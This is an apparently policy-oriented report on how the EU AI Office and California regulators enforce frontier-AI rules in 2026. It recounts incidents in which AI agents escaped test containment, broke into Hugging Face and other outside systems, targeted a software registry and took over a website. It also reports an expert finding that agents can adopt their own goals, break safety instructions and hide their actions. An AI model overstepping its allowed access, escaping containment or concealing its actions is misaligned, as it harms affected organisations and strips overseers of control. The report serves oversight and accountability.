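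The two bans on sexual images and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, should produce clearer evidence. The scandal over Grok's images broke in January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The bans were law by July, which suggests that legislators can move fast when the victims are visible.

A provider breaks the new bans if its system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The second test requires a regulator to judge whether the safeguards work, which Edelman's theory predicts it will avoid. However, an official can investigate a public image generator by trying to misuse it, subject to legal limits on testing for child abuse material, and victims have good reason to complain. If regulators don't act on widely reported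 breaches, it will be hard to explain this by the difficulty of detecting them.

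## The first use of EU powers over advanced AI models

No regulator is known to have punished anyone under the AI Act's bans, but the AI Office has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers, and some concerned the security of the most advanced models. The Office's questions, and how it acts on the answers, are the most direct evidence so far of how the EU will enforce its catastrophic-risk provisions.

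### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and the computers they run on.

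Officials can check a company's website to see whether it has published the training-data summary required by Article 53. The model evaluations required by Article 55 are harder to check, because officials can't tell from a document whether an evaluation was any good. Becker's and Edelman's theories therefore predict that the AI Office will begin with Article 53, and that it will mostly check documents when it turns to Article 55.

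Most of the providers with Article 55 duties have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may comply in other ways. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the European Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests and to give more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, but Meta had not.

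The Code also gives the Office commitments to check that are more definite than a general duty to reduce systemic risk. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted include reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. An official can ask for the reassessment, see when the company wrote it and check what changed as a result.

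Signing the Code is not good evidence that a company's practices are safe. MLex reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved in hacking incidents before the first requests went out, and two of the three companies had signed the Code. Three companies are far too few to show whether the Code makes a difference, but the incidents are a reason for the Office to question signatories as closely as non-signatories.

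### From dialogue to fine

The European Commission describes its technical compliance dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice". These talks began in August 2025, when the providers' duties took effect, and the Commission expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after it gained formal powers. It may use those powers when the talks are not enough.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
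|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal | Discuss a provider's practices and press for changes | Since August 2025 |
| Information request | Article 91 | Ask for documents and answers | August 2026, and again in the autumn |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test a model, with access to the model and its source code | None |
| Required measures | Article 93 | Request that a provider comply or reduce a risk | None |
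| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | Request limits on a model's availability, or its removal from the market | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None |

According to Christoph, the Office can evaluate a model if it has not gathered enough information, or if the Scientific Panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The alert could make up for a weakness of complaint-based enforcement, because the panel's experts can act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

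Even after it has started using formal powers, the Office may go back to the provider for a structured dialogue before it demands access to a model or requests measures. If the provider then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, as it can with AI systems.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent for every breach by a model provider, but some accounts misstate it. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for refusing to provide information or access, while Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions 7 percent, which is the maximum for violating the bans.

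### The first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the Commission before it could compel them to answer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies.

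The first formal requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he knows the process from their side.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about three subjects:

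- **Security.** It wanted to know how they protect their computer systems and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access they give to external testers and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how they track the use of a model after release.

The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose developers that had not published the required training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions.

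Other reports divide the requests differently. MLex groups the safety, security and training questions and reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. According to the Reuters story carried by Dunya News, the Commission asked more than 30 companies first about safety and later about copyright. Euractiv's version is probably the most reliable on this point, since it comes from an interview with Virkkunen and agrees with Mätzler's account of who received the Article 55 questions. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen told Reuters that they include Chinese companies.

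The Commission sent more letters about copyright than about safety, but the number of letters is a poor measure of its priorities. Few companies build models with systemic risk, and Virkkunen explained that some did not receive a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. A better indication is that the Commission chose the copyright group for gaps it could see from outside, such as a missing form or an unanswered letter. This fits theories that regulators enforce rules whose violations are easy to prove. The safety questions were about what developers do in practice, but a developer can answer them with a document, and the Office has not tested whether the practices work.

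The August requests were also a mild use of the power. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but according to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company that ignores the first.

### More questions in the autumn

On 9 October, Virkkunen held a special meeting with the Scientific Panel. The European Commission lists its subjects as loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable AI. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the earlier security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

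OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office made formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the clearest known example of the Office escalating from informal contact to a formal request because that contact had not produced enough.

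The Commission sent both companies more questions in November. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. It also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article from the news outlet Rapporteur. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

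The question about every instance is especially useful because a complete answer would let the Office see how often containment fails at these two companies, including failures that nobody outside noticed. The Office still depends on the companies to have detected the failures and to count them honestly.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers.

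### Which incidents companies report

Incident reporting is the Article 55 duty with the most public evidence. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and describe what they have done in response. The duty could play the same role for AI that the GDPR's breach notification rule plays for security.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it did not report a May 2026 incident in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. After the researchers made the incident public in September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office had received no official report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

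The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report.

If the researchers are right, the answer depends on the meaning of "serious incident". The Act's general definition covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These are all outcomes, so an agent that tries to break into a software registry and fails may cause none of them, although a safety regulator would want to hear about such a near miss.

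Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading this duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of its known incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover later ones.

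The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised discussion forum. On 8 September, AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying the Commission had received an incident report. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. OpenAI may have filed late, or the Commission may have received a report from someone else.

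OpenAI might also defend itself on timing. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the public doesn't know when OpenAI learned what its agents had done at RubyGems. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Office could not fine anyone until August. To punish OpenAI for not reporting the incident, the Office might have to show that OpenAI knew about it and still had a duty to report it after 2 August.

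#### The incentive to stay silent

A duty to report works only if silence costs a company more than reporting does. Suppose that reporting an incident leads to an investigation that delays a release and costs the company €50 million. If the company stays silent, someone discovers the incident with probability d. The company then faces the same investigation and also a fine, f, for failing to report. On average, silence is cheaper when

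d × (€50 million + f) < €50 million

| Fine for not reporting | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| €600 million, the ceiling for a company with €20 billion in turnover | 8% |
| €100 million | 33% |
| None | 100% |

Without a fine, a company is better off not reporting an incident unless it is certain to be discovered. The example leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when others reveal an incident it didn't report, which may be large for a company that sells itself as safe. Still, the Commission's reaction to the missing RubyGems report matters more than the incident itself, because if companies see that an unreported incident leads only to more questions, they will have less reason to report the next one.

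So far the Commission has relied on persuasion. Early in September it warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI then published further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The warning may have contributed to these steps, but so may the bad publicity. The Commission is not known to have opened a case over RubyGems.

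According to Bot Mutiny's summary, members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might therefore go unreported. The RubyGems case is one confirmed example of an unreported incident. It doesn't show how many others there are, so the Commission's request for a full list is more useful than a penalty for this one omission would be.

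### Models still in testing

The AI Act may not apply even to a serious incident, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's model all happened during tests.

The Commission has publicly interpreted the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks broadly. It told Soares that the duty applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Virkkunen made the same claim to Reuters. On this reading, a developer could break the law by testing a dangerous model in a badly secured environment, even if the model never escaped.

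A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews was more cautious. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The two readings would lead to different results if an escaped model broke into a hospital in Brazil and touched nothing in Europe. The AI Office could act against the developer for poor containment under the broad reading, but probably not under the official's, even though the next escape might reach a European hospital. The official's reading also turns a preventive duty into one that the Office enforces only after harm. That reading would explain why the Commission keeps asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether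 their incidents affected the EU.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejects even the narrower reading. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

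The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission. That phrase normally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, such as a company trying out a hiring tool on actual applicants. Nobody planned the test on Hugging Face, so a court could find that the phrase doesn't apply. Or it could decide that a test stops being a laboratory test once the model is inside another company's computers.

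Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He compared the problem to EU product liability rules, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

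The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better. Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so they know least about the danger at this stage, and a rule that applied only from release would not cover the riskiest tests. Scannell's reading gives more weight to the exemption, which legislators deliberately included, and to the principle that companies should be able to tell in advance what they can be fined for.

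Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This might avoid part of the dispute, because the Office would then be judging how the company manages risk, with the escape as evidence of poor management. A court would still have to accept that the duty to assess risks covers internal research, and legal experts doubt that it does.

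If the Commission wins that argument, it will still lack an ideal remedy. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern models on the market, so they don't suit a model that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators spell out which measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. Such a measure would probably do more than a fine to prevent another escape.

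### Whether to escalate

The record so far supports both a favourable and an unfavourable reading. In its first month with formal powers, the AI Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, all of which bear on catastrophic risk. It did so before it had dealt with copyright, although a missing summary of training data is far easier to prove than a weak evaluation. When the companies' voluntary documents fell short, it made formal requests, and scientists helped it write the later questions.

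But the Office has taken only the lowest formal step, and it did so after incidents that had been in the news for weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic raised the alarms in July, and outside researchers did in September, so the fire-alarm theory explains much of the sequence. The Office's questions about model theft and outside testers went beyond those incidents, which suggests that it was not only reacting to the news. Nobody can tell whether it would have sent the questions in August if there had been no incidents that summer.

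Before the powers took effect, Christoph described two ways the Office could start. It could ask every signatory of the Code how it was meeting its commitments, which would make such questions routine and reveal gaps early. Or it could wait for a specific failure, which would signal that it meant to react to problems rather than look for them. The Office's actual approach has been somewhere between the two.

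Christoph also compares the pace with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which gave the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta later, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. By that standard, four months of questions without a fine is normal, and opening proceedings in December or January would keep roughly the same pace. But the team that enforced the platform rules was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

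Several groups want the Commission to move faster. The open letter to EU leaders in November asked it to follow its information requests with every further enforcement step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems had already attacked European computer systems. Uuk, quoted by Soares, has written that information requests are a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

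The Commission replies that it is already enforcing the rules and has adequate powers. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps.

The Commission has sound legal reasons for caution. If it fined OpenAI and a court then held that the Act doesn't cover testing, developers would know that they could run dangerous tests without fear of the AI Office. Italy's data protection authority lost its ChatGPT fine over jurisdiction. Spending a few more weeks establishing what happened, and whom it affected in the EU, might prevent a similar defeat.

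The AI Office risks asking more questions without advancing the case, as happened with examiners' findings at Silicon Valley Bank. By late November, it had sent at least two sets of questions about the same incidents, while California had chosen to sue OpenAI. An evaluation under Article 92 would be a more informative next step than another letter, because officials or their experts would test a model themselves. The Office seems to be preparing for this kind of work, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk.

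It is unclear what the Office would look for in such a case. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announces an assessment of the Hugging Face incident by 40 experts convened by the United Nations. They concluded that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

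The Office could prove the first kind of failure from network settings and access logs. Proving the second would take months of expert testing, and the experts might disagree about the results. Becker's model therefore predicts a case about security. Such a case would be worth bringing because better containment reduces the harm a badly trained agent can do. But a company could comply by building a stronger test environment without changing how it trains its agents.

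The procedure for future cases about AI systems, such as a chatbot or an agent that a provider builds on its own model, is still in draft. The draft does not cover the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supports the proposed limitation periods and the rules on access to the case file. It also asks for equal treatment over time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection would be particularly useful in cases about agents, since the AI Office learned of the RubyGems incident without any official report from OpenAI.

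## California's frontier AI law and the state's suit against OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over the incident that the AI Office is still asking questions about. The state's own law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, it was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced models of their time. But the first page of the state's complaint instead cites two much older laws that were not written for AI.

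### A law that enforces a company's own promises

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities in a model, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to follow its framework or failing to publish a required document.

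The law specifies which topics a developer's framework must cover but not how safe a model must be. A developer has to describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities but can set them at any level. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a standard by requiring developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. To enforce a standard like that, the state would have to prove what a careful developer would have done, and each side would bring its own experts. A promise is easier to enforce because the state only has to show that the company made it and didn't keep it.

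SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce, but it gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose two developers each release a model without testing whether it tries to escape human control. One had promised to run that test before every release, and the other had promised only to consider relevant risks. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although their models may be equally dangerous. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

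Developers also have reasons to promise more than the law requires. Customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to fairly specific steps. The low penalty ceiling may also encourage stronger promises, since a company risks little money by making one it might break. Developers have to publish each version of their frameworks, so anyone can check whether they get vaguer over time.

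The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a company's promises, but it is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four categories cover incidents that have already caused injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably had to report it under SB 53 only if it fitted the fourth category.

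### The missing risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. Each tier has its own safeguards.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. No tiers had appeared for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, said that when companies write their frameworks it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that they then have to follow those rules.

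OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. OpenAI evaluated all three releases under the older framework and gave Astra the highest possible rating for cyber risk. The dispute over cyberattacks may therefore be mostly about which label OpenAI had to use. Loss of control is a more serious omission because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess it.

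If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, it should probably have published a summary, though SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and some security details. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its framework. Its best defence is probably that the older evaluations serve the same purpose under another name. That could succeed, because it is unclear how closely a developer must follow the wording of its framework.

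The four categories are also the ones that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, which suggests that OpenAI wrote the framework partly for EU regulators. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. But because the law penalises a large developer for not following its framework, California's Attorney General may be able to enforce a promise that a company made to satisfy European officials.

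The possible penalty is small. A court might count three violations, one per release, for a maximum of $3 million, or twelve, one per missing tier, for a maximum of $12 million. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty, and the Attorney General has not announced a case over the tiers.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Alabama acted before California. Its attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 24 August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

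California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into OpenAI in the first six days of September. The California Attorney General's 1 October notice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), dates the announcement to September, and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) covered it on 6 September, citing Politico. Bonta served the subpoena on 30 September. The same day, he called the matter a "top priority" and said his office was looking very closely at Anthropic as well, according to Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

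Bonta had already negotiated concessions from OpenAI in October 2025, when the company wanted to change its corporate structure. He said they would ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks describes a binding agreement under which an internal committee must review the safety and security of each model. The state thus obtained a specific promise from one company without using SB 53.

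The state says its subpoena produced little. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta went to court less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this kind of escalation when a company won't cooperate. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has yet decided which account is right.

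OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public therefore knew of about a third of the incidents at most. Regulators rarely get a number like this, and the state obtained it by investigating. The count covers only incidents OpenAI noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

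Insiders are another possible source. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect staff who go to outside evaluators. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. One of the three confirmed that they had been the contact for two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

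### The laws behind the suit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, which date from 1872. Its introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) or the accounts by Johnson and Xinhua. On its face, then, the state's first known court case over loss of control of an AI model rests on general law.

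The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, by citing a breach of it to prove unfair competition. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law. The state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises. It is unclear from published accounts of the suit whether the state relies on SB 53 in this way. Even if it does, it seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

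| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The developer broke its framework, skipped a document or report, or misled people about catastrophic risk | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Someone unreasonably and substantially interfered with a right the public shares |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | The cost of removing the nuisance |
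| Orders to change conduct | None in the penalty clause | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney General only | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Mainly public authorities |

The court orders available under the older laws are probably the best reason to use them. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect how OpenAI tests its models, but a court order could require safer testing. The state also doesn't have to show that the incident meets SB 53's definitions, which require mass casualties, very large damage or particular kinds of deception. Courts have also been interpreting the older laws for longer, so Bonta's lawyers don't have to be the first to argue what each term means.

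#### Misleading statements and nuisance

One of the state's two kinds of accusation is that OpenAI misled people. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but the state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. To prove this, the state can compare OpenAI's statements with its internal records. Like SB 53, this accusation works best against a company that promised a great deal, because a developer that had never described its test environments would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone about them.

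The other accusation is that the testing was dangerous, regardless of what OpenAI had said about it. The nuisance claim is based on this accusation, and the testing could also count as an "unfair" practice. A judge would have to decide how carefully a developer must contain a model that can hack, a standard that SB 53 doesn't set. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

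Nuisance law may not fit the facts well. A public nuisance usually affects a community or a large number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The attack at the centre of the suit was on one company, Hugging Face, which found that the agents had opened five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services. OpenAI says it has since isolated its test environments better. The state answers that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that anything connected to the internet could be next. A court will have to decide whether a risk spread over the whole public is enough to count as a public nuisance.

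#### Penalties and orders

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation.

| One violation for each... | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
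|---|---|---|
| loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| customer whom OpenAI misled (hypothetical number) | 100,000 | $500 million |

The suit would cost OpenAI less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53 on the first count, but more than any plausible SB 53 case on the second. The larger figure is possible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately, at $1,250 each. But the judge has discretion over the amount, and the state must first prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

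OpenAI's public defence is that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Other developers have had incidents, and Bonta has said he is looking at Anthropic. But if other companies have the same problem, that is mainly a reason to sue them too. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that its precautions matched those of careful competitors.

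The case has barely begun. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer isn't due before mid-December. No ruling had been reported by early December.

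### Other plaintiffs, New York and Washington

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, over the safety of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten charges, including unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. California's suit has much the same legal basis, so Bonta could probably have brought it even if SB 53 had never passed.

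Four nonprofits have gone further than either state. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with Public Citizen and two other groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of exposing the public to catastrophe. The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If true, this rules out one of the remedies Shavell considered for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause.

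The nonprofits will probably find it harder than Bonta to get a court to hear their case. A private party must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which gives these groups a way to meet it. They would then have to persuade a judge to restrain an industry over harms that mostly haven't happened yet, while Bonta can point to a specific attack.

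New York will become the second state with a frontier AI law when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53, under which developers must publish a framework and follow it. Her version keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than SB 53's, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Through the veto of SB 1047 and the changes to the RAISE Act, California and New York have both rejected a general safety standard for frontier models and chosen to enforce companies' promises.

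The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers nationally, is also investigating OpenAI and other developers, and Duball wrote on 2 October that the inquiry looked likely to escalate. The FTC's main power is to enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it too would be using older law. That power could also give some force to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in the autumn. The commitments are not binding, but the FTC has long treated a broken public promise as deception.

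Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Barmann reported in mid-November 2026 that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

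General law is less exposed to a federal override. The ban that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 exempted laws that treat AI like everything else. If Congress adopted a similar exemption, SB 53 might be overridden while Bonta's suit continued, though OpenAI would surely argue that a court order about model testing is itself AI regulation.

### Catastrophic risk under general law

California's choice partly contradicts the theories that predict regulators will bring easy cases. The missing risk tiers were a public breach with a vocal complainant, and the state could have tried to prove it largely from OpenAI's website. Bonta instead brought a technical case about containment. Becker's model allows for this because the incident was much more serious than the missing risk tiers. The fire-alarm theory fits better, because the state acted after an attack with an identifiable victim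 and weeks of news coverage.

A count of cases under SB 53 would therefore understate California's response to AI risk, because it would show no known enforcement even though the state has sued one of the world's leading AI developers over a loss of control. Measures of the enforcement gap need to separate action on a risk from enforcement of a particular duty. California is acting on the risk of losing control of AI, but the duty to follow a published framework remains untested.

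General law can reach companies that SB 53 misses. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and a developer can't escape the nuisance claim by promising little. But general law tends to be used after something has gone wrong, and it can be slow. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint for nuisance, and other California counties and cities joined the case. Three companies settled it in 2019 for $305 million. A developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the technology at issue many times before a case like that ended. A court can issue a temporary order sooner if the state asks for one and shows that the danger is pressing.

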